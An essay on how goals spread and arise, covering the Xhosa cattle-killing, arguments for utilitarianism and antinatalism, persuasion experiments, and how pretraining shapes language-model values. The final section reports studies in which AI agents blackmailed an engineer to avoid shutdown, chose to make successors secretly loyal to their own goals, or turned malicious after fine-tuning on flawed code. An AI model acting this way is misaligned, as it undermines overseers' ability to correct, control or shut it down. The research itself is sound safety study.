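A ship brought lungsickness, an incurable cattle disease, to the Cape in 1853. It killed as many as 100,000 Xhosa cattle, and one chief, Phatho, lost 2,400 of his 2,500. Nobody could eat the meat of an infected animal, and it was illegal to sell the hide of one that had died of the disease. A man who expected to lose his herd anyway had less to lose by slaughtering it. The Xhosa also wanted an explanation for the disease, and executing suspected witches had not stopped it.

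The Xhosa had just lost a war in which British troops burned their crops and took their cattle. The new governor, Sir George Grey, was placing British magistrates over the chiefs. When news came that Russia was fighting Britain in the Crimea, several earlier prophets announced that the Russians were dead Xhosa warriors on their way home to free their people.

Lungsickness influenced where people killed their cattle by making the prophecy attractive, but people also had to trust the prophet. Peires (1986), in *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, describes a chief named Feni, who opposed the killing until April 1857. He began to slaughter after lungsickness reached his herd, even though the prophecy had failed several times by then. The disease never reached the cattle of another chief, Anta, whose chiefdom was the only one that took no part. The Mfengu, nearby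 allies of the colony, reportedly lost at least 90 per cent of their cattle to the disease, yet almost all of them refused to kill the rest.

### Believers, refusers and failed dates

Nongqawuse first set the resurrection for August 1856. When nothing happened, the Xhosa king, Sarhili, said that people had sold cattle instead of sacrificing them. After later dates passed, believers blamed those who had refused to kill their cattle, reasoning that the new cattle could not rise while any of the old ones were alive. As long as some people held out, each failure gave believers a reason to press them harder, and the two sides came close to civil war.

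Peires estimates that about 15 per cent of the Xhosa refused. He bases this mainly on the number of men still in seven badly affected chiefdoms at the end of 1857, assuming that those who had left were believers. The figure is rough, because some refusers probably left too and some believers stayed.

The Xhosa called believers "soft", meaning willing to put the common good first, and refusers "hard", which also meant stingy. Many leading refusers were rich men who had begun to sell meat and grain that they were expected by custom to share. One of them, Soga, had eight wives and made his neighbours pay for his corn. Women mostly supported the movement, perhaps because it promised to end their heavy work and, for widows, to bring back their husbands. But families split in different ways, and neither age nor religion reliably predicted who would believe.

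Here selection within groups and selection between them worked in opposite directions. For the year that the movement was growing, chiefs who believed were popular and chiefs who opposed it lost followers. Chief Kama, a Christian, lost most of his to a nephew who believed. After the famine, the believing districts emptied as people fled to other chiefdoms, including those of chiefs who had rejected the prophecy. But several of the chiefs who rejected it were also allies of the colony, and some had gained land from it, so their districts might have attracted refugees whatever the chiefs had thought of the prophecy.

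### Whether the belief died with its carriers

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit draws a general lesson from these events in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. Nobody believes the prophecy today, he argues, because it destroyed the community that held it. A virus that kills its hosts too fast spreads poorly, and a belief that kills the people who hold it should disappear in the same way. He expects the worst ideologies that persist to direct their harm at outsiders. (His larger concern is with ideas that spread among AI systems and so do not depend on human survival.)

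A commenter on the essay objected that there are now more than nine million Xhosa. Kulveit could reply that he was predicting the end of the belief. The belief did end, but his explanation requires the believers to have died, and most of them survived. According to Peires, some 80 per cent of the Xhosa starved or lost their homes. These people numbered at least 80,000, so the population must have been around 100,000. If 85 per cent believed, and everyone who starved was a believer, about 45,000 believers survived. They gave up the prophecy after its last date passed in May 1857, when they had no cattle left to kill but had also seen the prophecy fail.

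The risk of death did not stop the belief from becoming so destructive, either. Between 1816 and 1819 an earlier prophet, Nxele, had told people to kill their red cattle and destroy stores of corn so that the dead would rise. Around 1850 the war-doctor Mlanjeni had told people to sacrifice yellow and dun-coloured cattle. People survived these milder orders and remembered the prophets, and some thought Nxele would return. When Nongqawuse demanded that people kill every animal, her followers already knew most of the ideas behind her demand.

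Much of the tradition also outlived the disaster. Believers had expected a redeemer called Sifuba-sibanzi, the Broad-Chested One, and Peires finds that prophecies about him remained influential well into the twentieth century. In one from the late nineteenth century, his reign of peace follows a time of quarrels within families and does not require anyone to kill cattle. People seem to have continued to hope for him after dropping the instruction that had ruined them.

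This supports a weaker version of Kulveit's claim. A practice that ruins everyone who adopts it is unlikely to last for generations, either because its followers die or because they and their neighbours learn from the result. But that does little to protect the first people who adopt it. The cattle-killing took thirteen months, which was far too little time for either process to prevent it.

### Whether groups evolve or leaders decide

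Critics of cultural group selection say that groups change too fast and borrow too freely from one another for selection to act on them, and that leaders' choices explain most of what happens to groups. All three objections have some force in these cases.

The Shakers kept their rule of celibacy for more than two hundred years, long enough for selection to act on it. Other groups have dropped a dangerous rule before it could destroy them. The Mormon church officially gave up polygamy in 1890, when the US government was seizing its property, and kept growing. A church that can change its rules to save itself may survive for a very long time, but its survival is then weak evidence about the rules it began with.

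Borrowing is a more general problem. Boyd and Richerson describe successful American churches as having a long tradition of adopting good ideas and abandoning bad ones. They suggest that one bad idea was hiring college-educated ministers, who were too often dull preachers full of doubts. If a church sees its neighbour growing and copies its style of preaching, the style spreads even though neither church has died. This is still cultural selection, but among practices rather than whole institutions. Copying also makes churches more alike, which weakens selection among them, as it would between the two communes.

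Leaders also mattered. King Sarhili's support gave the cattle-killing much of its authority, and Emma King's decision closed Canterbury to newcomers. Such choices are an alternative to selection only if leaders can foresee which ones will work, and most evidently cannot. Founders of communes presumably wanted them to last, yet the average secular commune in Sosis's comparison lasted less than seven years. Leaders' choices made groups differ, but what happened to the groups afterwards depended on much that the leaders had not foreseen.

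The founders' own reasoning went mostly into combining existing ideas. Smith borrowed nearly all of his theology, as Boyd and Richerson stress, though he combined it on an unusual scale. Ann Lee, who led the first Shakers, had lost four young children before she concluded that sex was the root of sin. Her life may explain why the idea convinced her, but Christians had admired celibacy for many centuries. The Hutterites took the idea of owning property in common from the New Testament's account of the first Christians. Nongqawuse's uncle Mhlakaza, who helped to spread her prophecies, had been a servant to an Anglican archdeacon and knew most of the liturgy by heart. The expectation that the dead would rise bodily came from missionaries, and Xhosa beliefs about ancestors and sacrifice made it easy to accept.

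Followers also reasoned, often well. Chief Mhala asked why cattle should not rise if people could, since God had created both on the same day. Nxele's son Mjuza, who thought his father would return from the dead, was ready to believe Nongqawuse until he visited her and decided she was a fraud. King Sarhili also visited her and was convinced.

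## Utilitarianism, effective altruism and antinatalism as goals reached by argument

Mjuza and King Sarhili both thought about Nongqawuse's prophecy and reached opposite conclusions, but neither had invented it. Other goals seem to have originated in reasoning. Utilitarianism is the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. Members of the effective altruism movement, which began around 2010, try to find out which uses of their money and careers help others most. Antinatalists believe that it is wrong to have children. Defenders of these views publish their arguments and invite readers to find mistakes in them, so if reflection produces any human goals, it should have produced these.

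People can use reasoning to invent a goal, to choose among goals that others already hold, or to justify a goal they have picked up from friends and teachers. In the last case, their reasons may be excellent but still not explain why they have the goal.

Antinatalism lowers genetic fitness more directly than almost any other belief. Like the Shakers, antinatalists have no children to pass their beliefs on to, and an antinatalist who persuades a sister not to have children will also have fewer nieces and nephews. Under Hamilton's rule, giving to distant strangers only reduces the donor's fitness, because donor and recipient are hardly related. But someone in a rich country who gives away a tenth of their salary may still have as many children as before.

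### The case for helping strangers

The philosopher Peter Singer set out the best-known argument in his 1972 essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*.

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter or medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so.
3. By giving to aid organizations, we can prevent such suffering and death at that kind of cost.
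4. So we ought to give, and keep giving until a further gift would cost us something comparably important.

The second premise is more demanding than it sounds. It requires anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes, and it makes no exception for children who are far away or for cases in which thousands of other people could also help. *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate of about $3,340 for preventing one death from malaria. A person who accepts the premise, and thinks a child's life matters more than a holiday, will have to give up many holidays and donate the money instead.

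Critics can agree that we should rescue the child in the pond but reject the general premise. They might say that we owe more to people in front of us, or that we owe only our fair share of what everyone should give. Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, offers a deeper argument for counting everyone's interests equally. People who defend their conduct to others cannot just say that they benefit from it. They need a reason that others could accept, which means counting their own interests no more than anyone else's.

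Some principles that don't favour the speaker are still not utilitarian, such as "everyone should look after himself" and "never lie". Singer asks why anyone should accept such principles. If the answer is that everyone does better under them, then everyone's interests are the real standard. If the speaker merely prefers them, we can weigh that preference along with everyone else's. If the speaker thinks they are true whatever anybody wants, he has to explain what such truths are and how we know them, which Singer thought nobody had plausibly done. That leaves the principle of equal consideration of interests.

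However, we can ask the same questions about the principle of equal consideration. Singer replies that the principle relies only on the facts that we have interests and can see them from a broader point of view. But being able to take that view does not oblige anyone to act on it, and he admits that a consistent egoist could remain unmoved by any objection.

### The case against having children

The South African philosopher David Benatar argues for antinatalism in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He compares a world in which a person exists with one in which that person never exists.

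| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Its presence is bad | Its absence is good |
| Pleasure | Its presence is good | Its absence is not bad |

The asymmetry is in the right-hand column. Benatar holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing as far as pain is concerned, and no disadvantage as far as pleasure is concerned. It follows that coming into existence is always a harm, and Benatar accepts that this would be true even of a blissful life that contained a single pinprick. He then argues that real lives contain far more suffering than people admit, and that parents may not impose a serious harm on someone who gains nothing by it. (He does not conclude that people should kill themselves, because someone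 who already exists can lose by dying.)

He defends the asymmetry mainly by arguing that it explains judgments most people already make. They think it is wrong to create a child who will suffer terribly, but they don't think couples have a duty to create happy children. They feel sorry for people suffering in a distant country, but not for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

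One objection is that the table judges absent pain and absent pleasure by different standards. If the absence of pain can be good with nobody to benefit from it, the absence of pleasure can be bad with nobody to suffer from it. If an absence has to be good or bad *for* someone, both entries in the right-hand column should be neutral. Benatar would answer that a symmetrical table cannot explain the common judgments. But a stronger duty to avoid harm than to provide benefits would explain several of them without implying that every birth is a harm.

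Even readers who reject the argument can see how someone might reason from ordinary judgments to a conclusion that almost nobody wanted. We would expect this if reflection could produce new goals.

### Reasoning beyond what evolution favoured

Singer compares reasoning to an escalator. Someone may step on intending to go a few metres and find it hard to get off before the top. People evolved the ability to reason, and because they lived in groups, they had to justify themselves to their neighbours. Once they could ask whether a rule was fair to everyone in the tribe, they could also ask whether it was fair to outsiders, even though asking did nothing to spread their genes. Darwin had made a similar suggestion in *The Descent of Man*. Singer expects any rational, social beings, even in another galaxy, to move towards impartiality, though other forces may hold them back. His Project Syndicate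 column *Are Humans Getting Better* describes how moral concern has widened from the tribe to the nation, then to all humanity and finally to animals.

One of his examples is inheritance law. The French state used to confiscate a German's property in France when he died. The revolutionary National Assembly abolished this rule in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. Napoleon's code soon limited the reform to citizens of countries that treated French people equally well, but France removed that restriction in 1819.

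This is consistent with the escalator, but a state that wants foreigners to buy land also has a selfish reason to let their heirs keep it. Singer also mentions Plato, who fits the escalator less well. Few people have reasoned more persistently than Plato, yet he argued only that Greeks should not enslave other Greeks in war, and was content for them to enslave everyone else.

Singer has also used evolution to argue that impartiality is correct. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) claim that impartiality survives the evolutionary critique of morality. They argue that we should distrust our feeling that our own interests and children matter more, because natural selection would have given us that feeling whether or not it was true, whereas it would not have given us a belief in universal benevolence. Guy Kahane replied in *Evolution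 and impartiality* that this argument undermines itself, because if an evolutionary origin discredits partiality, it also discredits the conviction that suffering is bad. If we can defend that conviction despite its origin, the argument against partiality fails.

Kahane writes about what we should believe, but his point also bears on where the goal came from. If the belief that suffering is bad has evolutionary roots, reasoning has at most extended a concern that people already had. Even if natural selection would never have favoured universal benevolence, cultural selection rather than reasoning might have produced it, since a religion that welcomes converts from every nation can outgrow one that does not.

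### Inventing a doctrine

Pinker thinks that models of transmission explain how ideas become popular, but not where they come from. This seems more plausible for philosophical arguments than for most of culture. Boyd and Richerson compare his view with a mistaken theory of Darwin's ally T. H. Huxley, who thought that new species arose in large jumps and that selection then determined which ones spread. The theory fails in biology because random mutation almost never produces a complex organ in one step. But they concede part of Pinker's view, because people do not innovate at random, and a thinker could in principle produce a complex doctrine in one step.

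They reply that people rarely do so, and give the ship's compass as an example. Chinese diviners placed polished magnetic spoons on smooth surfaces, sailors later floated magnetized needles on water, and others mounted the needle on a pin. Europeans added a card with 32 points. Compass makers replaced the iron nails in the box with brass screws to avoid disturbing the needle.

The history of utilitarianism looks much the same. Francis Hutcheson wrote of the greatest happiness for the greatest numbers in 1725, decades before Jeremy Bentham made a similar principle the basis for criticizing laws. Henry Sidgwick worked out the case for universal benevolence in 1874. Singer added the example of the child drowning in a pond, and effective altruists added methods for comparing charities. Benatar also had predecessors, including the philosopher Jan Narveson, who argued in the 1960s that we have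 a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones.

So Boyd and Richerson seem right about the size of the steps. But many of the people who took them understood which problem they were solving, whereas the people who wrote witch-hunting manuals apparently did not. This is guided variation, and it makes reflection a source of the doctrine, even though many people did the reflecting over two and a half centuries.

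If reasoning leads towards impartiality, people who had no contact with one another should have reached it independently. The clearest case is the school of Mozi, who taught in China in the fifth century BCE and had no known influence on Hutcheson or Bentham. The Mohists argued that people should care for everyone impartially, and they judged practices by their benefits to all. Mozi asked his opponents to imagine leaving for a war from which they might not return, and whether they would entrust their parents, wives and children to a friend who cared for others' families as he did for his own or to one who did not. He thought even critics of impartial care would choose the impartial friend.

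Mohism only partly resembles utilitarianism. The Mohists wanted wealth, social order and a large population, and they objected to long mourning partly because it kept husbands and wives apart. Their impartiality was therefore compatible with having many children. They also lived in disciplined communities under a grand master. In 381 BCE more than 180 of them reportedly chose to die with their leader, who could not hold a city he had promised to defend. The school faded after the unification of China in 221 BCE. Its writings survived, but hardly anyone lived by them for most of the next two thousand years. People can evidently arrive at something like impartial concern independently, but the Mohists died out despite having good arguments.

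Antinatalist conclusions are also old. A chorus in Sophocles says it is best never to be born, and Ecclesiastes ranks the unborn above both the living and the dead. The Syrian poet al-Maʿarri, who died in 1057, called his birth a wrong done to him that he had not done to anyone else. These writers express despair about life and do not use anything like Benatar's table, so the conclusion seems easier to reach independently than the argument.

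### Whether ethics classes change what students eat

Most people who hold these goals did not invent them, so it matters whether arguments can persuade others. Singer thinks they can. In a column in The Jordan Times, he recalled students who had become vegetarian, begun giving to the poor or changed their career plans after taking his classes. Eric Schwitzgebel, another philosopher, had found that professional ethicists behave no better than other professors. Philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat was wrong, but reported eating it about as often.

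They studied the question with a third philosopher, Bradford Cokelet. Schwitzgebel predicted that a class on the ethics of meat would have no detectable effect on what students bought, while the other two predicted that students would buy less meat. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer divided 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside into two groups for *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020). One group read an article by James Rachels, which argues that the pleasure of eating meat cannot justify the suffering of farmed animals, and discussed it for 50 minutes. These students could also watch a video with footage from factory farms. The other group spent the same time studying charity.

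Campus meal cards recorded 13,642 purchases by 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the first group and stayed at 52 per cent in the second. The drop was about one meat purchase in eight, and it seemed to last at least several weeks. The researchers also arranged $10 restaurant vouchers for the students, but only a third used them. In both groups, 10 per cent of those who did chose a meal without meat or fish.

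The fall came from many students buying a little less meat. Among those with enough purchases to judge, only one appeared to have turned vegetarian. Students' stated views on the ethics of meat accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in how much of it they bought. The charity group, who had read an article by Singer against spending on luxuries, were less inclined than the others to say they would avoid such spending.

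Students in the meat classes might have been imitating their instructors, who were all vegetarians, or reacting to the video. In a second experiment, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer used mostly instructors who ate meat, and showed the video to only about half of the 730 students. Meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of all purchases by students who took the class, while it stayed at about 30 per cent among 226 students who had not. Among students who took the class but did not see the video, it fell to 25 per cent, a drop that was barely statistically significant. The instructor's diet made no detectable difference to purchases. The share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, with the same rise whether or not they saw the video.

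This is fairly good evidence that reading and discussion can change behaviour without shocking images or a vegetarian teacher, although the purchase records covered only 113 of the 730 students. Classmates may still have influenced the students. At the end of the session, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day. In one discussion group 1 student in 19 pledged, and in another 11 in 14 did. One instructor saw a student stand up and announce a pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

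The wider literature is much less encouraging. Green, Smith and Mathur (2025), in *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, combined trials of 112 interventions on about 87,000 people. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, so a typical person who received an intervention ate less meat than about 53 per cent of those who did not, compared with 50 per cent if the interventions had no effect. Appeals to animal welfare had an average effect of 0.03 standard deviations. When the researchers corrected for the tendency to publish positive results, the overall effect fell to 0.01, which they could not distinguish from zero.

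An hour of discussion may persuade people better than a leaflet, and some effects last. Records of more than 100,000 meals show that students who had learned about meat and climate change were still eating less meat three years later. But neither Riverside study assigned all its students at random, so where these studies conflict with the larger body of trials, the trials deserve more weight.

### Which arguments win followers

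Arguments for giving to charity did badly in early tests. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) describes four experiments that compared philosophical arguments with a story about a child whose life had been improved by donations. Schwitzgebel recalled in Nautilus that stories raised donations and arguments never did. Lindauer and colleagues got better results with a version of Singer's drowning-child argument that also explained why evolution makes us care less about distant people. They asked 975 Americans how much of a possible $100 prize they would give away. People who read no appeal offered $36 on average, those who read the argument $42, and those who saw an appeal with a photograph of one needy child $46. The difference between the argument and the photograph could easily be due to chance.

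Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then held a contest for arguments, and their team later tested all 90 entries on about 9,000 people, who could donate part of a possible $10 bonus. Schwitzgebel (2024) reports the results in *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity?* They suggest that the most persuasive arguments are not always the best reasoned. Readers gave $3.76 on average after arguments that mentioned children and $3.26 after those that did not. They gave slightly less after arguments that answered objections ($3.29) than after those that ignored them ($3.45). That last difference is small and could be due to chance or to other differences between the arguments. If answering objections does reduce donations, a movement that kept only the arguments that raised the most money would gradually stop answering its critics.

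The most successful entry, which brought in $4.88, was adapted by its author from text that Lindauer and colleagues had already shown to work. In this small-scale selection among arguments, people tried many, noticed which ones raised money, and reused them with additions. Philosophers have published arguments for many goals, most of which have no followers. We hear about the few goals that recruited people, so it is unsurprising that their followers can cite a persuasive argument.

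A movement can gain members by persuading only a small fraction of its audience. If one reader in a thousand reorganizes their life around an argument, 100,000 readers yield 100 recruits, an effect that experiments with a few hundred students would not detect. But those recruits also need a reason to persist. A philosophy teacher who commented on Schwitzgebel's results said that several of his students had begun giving after reading Singer, but the ones he followed up with had stopped once the semester ended.

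In 2009, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two philosophers at Oxford, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income. Career advisers, local groups and conferences followed. In the effective altruism movement's own surveys, members often say they first heard of it from someone they knew. The central argument had hardly changed since Singer's 1972 essay, so organizations and friendships probably explain much of the movement's growth. Better evidence about charities also helped, because it made Singer's third premise easier to believe.

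The effects of friendship and argument are hard to separate in individual cases, including Singer's own. By his account, he began to question eating meat in 1970, when Richard Keshen, a fellow student at Oxford, avoided a meat dish when they had lunch together and explained why. Singer could not find a good answer to Keshen's reasons, and he and his wife became vegetarians.

### Wanting what admired people want

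The AI researcher Steven Byrnes thinks other people's opinions influence us through reward as well as by exposing us to arguments. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he proposes that the human brain has an innate "approval reward", a signal that makes people more likely to repeat the thoughts and actions that led to it. The signal is strongest when someone we are talking to is pleased with us, but it also occurs when we imagine what a friend or hero would think.

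Byrnes offers a possible explanation for why people adopt values sincerely instead of just pretending to. He argues that a robot whose makers rewarded it for visibly following rules would learn to want them to notice it following rules. He suggests that human brains respond to a person's own thoughts as if admired friends could read them, so people take pride in having a value even if nobody is watching. He concludes that the desires we endorse are roughly those that would "impress our friends and idols", though he allows for exceptions.

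One of Byrnes's examples is "earning to give", taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the salary. Most people who hear of someone doing this suspect the person really wants the money. He says the practice has become more common, probably because there is now a community that admires it.

The proposal is speculative, and the brain cells that would produce the signal are hypothetical. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that people could come to find approval rewarding through general learning abilities, without a special mechanism. In either case, approval is useful because a scolding teaches a child to avoid poisonous mushrooms more safely than eating one does.

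Approval can spread a value only after someone holds it, which is a more serious problem for explaining new goals. The first people to earn to give had few admirers. Byrnes could say that they imagined the approval of philosophers they had read, but if any imagined audience counts, the theory can explain almost any desire. People also choose their heroes partly for the values those heroes hold. A student who admires Singer because his argument seems right has not adopted the argument merely to please him. The Riverside results fit this mixed picture, since the instructor's diet had no detectable effect on what students bought, while pledges seemed to depend on the group.

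### Reasons found afterwards

Someone may join an effective altruism group because its members are good company and only later read Singer and agree with him. A man who never wanted children may later read Benatar and find a moral reason not to have them. In such cases the argument may help sustain the goal, but it did not produce it.

One way to tell whether people hold a goal because of an argument is to see what they do when an argument fails. In 2017 GiveWell, which recommends charities to many effective altruists, endorsed No Lean Season, a programme that helped poor Bangladeshis travel to find seasonal work. It withdrew the recommendation the next year, after a large trial did not show the expected benefits. Reasoning clearly had some influence on where the money went. But the trial could not test the goal of helping others as much as possible, and nobody gave up that goal because of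 it.

It is harder to find out whether people would give up the goal itself. In 1981 Singer defended impartiality partly by denying that moral truths exist independently of what anyone wants. By 2012 he was defending the objectivity of ethics, but still concluded that impartiality was right. Perhaps impartiality is right, and more than one line of reasoning leads to it. Or perhaps the conviction came first, from something like the horror of seeing a child drown, and he would have looked for a new argument whenever an old one failed.

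## What pretraining on human text passes on to language models

Researchers can test how text shapes a language model by training two copies from scratch on texts that differ in one respect, then comparing how the copies behave. Nobody can run a similar experiment on Singer by raising him again without the books and friends that influenced him, to see whether he would still arrive at impartiality.

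In pretraining, a language model learns to predict human-written text. Developers then use post-training to turn it into an assistant. Nearly everything people have written is a product of cultural evolution, from scripture and moral philosophy to the *Hammer of Witches*. If pretraining passes on values from this text, a model has some of those values before its developers try to teach it any of their own.

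### How prediction leads to characters

During pretraining, the model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it gave the actual next word a probability of *q*, its error is −log *q*, which is zero when *q* is 1 and grows without limit as *q* approaches zero. A program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error slightly, and repeats this over an enormous collection of books, web pages and conversations.

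What people write depends on what they want, so a model that predicts text well needs some representation of their wants, even though pretraining does not explicitly specify any values. *The persona selection model*, by the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a short story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. He gives her a lukewarm reference. Anthropic argues that a model can produce such a passage only by representing what both characters want and believe.

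Anthropic uses the word "persona" for any character that a model can simulate. A pretrained model can already serve as a crude assistant if given a document laid out as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", because it predicts the Assistant's replies. On this account, post-training makes some versions of the Assistant more likely than others, but these are mostly personas that the model could already simulate.

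### Knowing a value, acting it out and holding it

A language model knows a human value, in a loose sense, if it can recognize when people would apply it. It can act out the value if it behaves accordingly when asked to play a suitable role. It holds the value by default if it behaves that way without being asked to play a particular role. A model can know a value without holding it by default, just as people can understand genetic fitness without aiming at it.

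There is strong evidence that language models represent human values. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models before and after post-training. Pretraining alone had produced separate internal patterns for five kinds of moral concern that psychologists distinguish, such as care and loyalty. Post-training then changed these patterns differently in different model families.

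Pretrained models are also good at imitating people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) gathered records of psychological experiments on 208,021 participants and tested how well models predicted each response. Pretrained models almost always predicted responses better than the assistants developers made from them. The average difference was small, about 0.1 standard deviations, but in one family of Chinese models it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over successive generations. Giving a model a participant's age, nationality and other details hardly improved its predictions, so models seem to imitate people in general better than individuals.

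Many of these experiments test habits of judgement, such as deciding whether "seaplane" is a real word, and provide little evidence about moral values. But they do suggest that an assistant's default character is not simply the average person in its training text. Researchers have to change the training text to find out how it shapes that character.

### Models raised on different stories about AI

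In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with four small models that differed only in what they had seen about AI. One learned from ordinary text. For another, the researchers removed most documents about AI and villainous machines such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which made up about 9 per cent of the pretraining text. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus artificial news articles, stories and papers, which added about 1 per cent. These showed AI systems facing important choices and behaving badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

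The researchers then described 4,174 situations to the models and offered two options in each. In one, an AI designing its successor could give it the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The artificial documents covered situations similar to only some of these. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before post-training.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations the added documents covered | Other situations |
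|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50 per cent, so the model trained on ordinary text scored close to chance. The stories of bad behaviour made it only slightly worse, while the stories of good behaviour had a much larger effect, which carried over to situations the stories did not cover.

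The second model, trained on text that hardly mentions AI, is the most informative about what real human writing passes on. It chose badly less often than the model trained on ordinary text, which is evidence that what people write about AI makes models behave worse. But it still chose badly in 22 to 31 per cent of cases, so writing about AI cannot be the whole explanation. The remaining bad choices may come from text about people who lie or seek power, or the model may be too small to understand the questions well.

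All four models then went through the same post-training. When the models were also instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one that had seen AI behaving well chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model that had seen extra examples of AI behaving badly also ended up better than the ordinary-text model. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away once a model represents it clearly. If so, counting the examples of good and bad AI behaviour in a model's training text is not enough to predict how it will behave after post-training.

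Early exposure made little difference. When the researchers added documents about good behaviour only at the very end of pretraining, using about a tenth as many, the model chose badly 15 per cent of the time after post-training, compared with 13 per cent when such documents had been present throughout.

Choosing between two described options is very different from acting, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour in more elaborate simulations. Anthropic's Claude 4 models, working as agents with access to a fictional organization's email, sometimes tried to avoid being shut down by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair. The researchers considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, but concluded that post-training had mostly failed to cover such situations, so the model treated the set-up as the opening of a dramatic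 story and behaved as AIs in such stories do. In a related test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about admirable AIs. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. This fits their explanation without proving it, because good stories could reduce blackmail whatever its cause. A firmer test would be to pretrain a large model without science fiction. Tice and colleagues did something similar with a small model and found that removing text about AI helped much less than adding good examples.

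### Traits that come as a package

The character traits that models learn from human text seem to come in groups, much as the Shakers' rules did. Developers can discover this when they fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code with security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), this happened in 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent for a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s.

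Anthropic's explanation is that each training example counts as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. By Bayes's rule, the probability of a persona after an example is proportional to

(its probability before) × (how likely that persona was to produce the example).

Suppose the Assistant starts with a 90 per cent chance of being a careful programmer, 9 per cent of being a careless one and 1 per cent of being a malicious one. On a given task, the careful programmer has a 1 per cent chance of writing flawed code, the careless one 30 per cent and the malicious one 60 per cent. After one flawed example, multiplying each starting chance by the chance of flawed code gives weights of 0.9, 2.7 and 0.6, so the malicious programmer's share rises from 1 to 14 per cent. After five flawed examples it is 78 per cent, and after ten it is 99 per cent.

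A commenter on *The persona selection model* objected that most people who write insecure code are merely careless, so if the fine-tuned model had stayed benign, the theory's defenders could have said they expected that too. One defender replied that the flaws in the training examples looked deliberate.

The calculation helps to show that the disagreement is about whether malicious programmers write such code more reliably than careless ones do. Their rarity stops mattering after enough examples only if they do. Nobody had measured this beforehand, so the critic is right that explaining the result afterwards is weak support for the theory. The calculation also predicts near-certainty that the character is malicious, while the model gave malicious answers only 6 to 20 per cent of the time. A malicious character would not have to answer maliciously every time, but fine-tuning probably resembles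 this kind of inference only loosely.

Evidence from inside the models is more convincing. Anthropic cites a study of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in which this kind of fine-tuning strengthened an internal pattern that was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. The model behaved worse when researchers strengthened the pattern directly and better when they weakened it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a pattern that was shared by four unrelated kinds of bad training data and existed in the model before any fine-tuning. Blocking it during fine-tuning prevented the broad change in character, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced the change. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined four models and found that switching on a single pattern produced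 misbehaviour in up to 62 per cent of answers, compared with 35 per cent after fine-tuning.

These interventions show that characters from pretraining can cause a model's behaviour. But fine-tuning may do more than change which character the model plays. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that fine-tuned models also became worse at keeping characters apart and gave less consistent answers when playing the same character.

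### Which people's values

Human values differ between societies, and the people who wrote the training text are not a representative sample of humanity. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) compared three small models with results from the World Values Survey. Researchers use this survey to place countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and one from survival to self-expression values.

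When the researchers put survey questions to the models directly, all three scored near the Western countries, at the secular and self-expressive end. But many of the answers were evasive. One model declined to answer 30 per cent of the questions when asked to reply as a person with a detailed national profile, and 40 per cent of another's answers were near the middle of the scale. So the researchers wrote 600 dilemmas, such as whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones, and measured the probability each model assigned to each choice. On this test the models were even more secular and self-expressive.

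Giving the models a detailed profile of a person from Vietnam or India brought their choices closer to those countries' survey results, so the models had learned more about these cultures than their default answers reflected. When the researchers altered a model's internal activity to move it along one scale, it tended to move along the other too, much as the two kinds of values are correlated in the human surveys.

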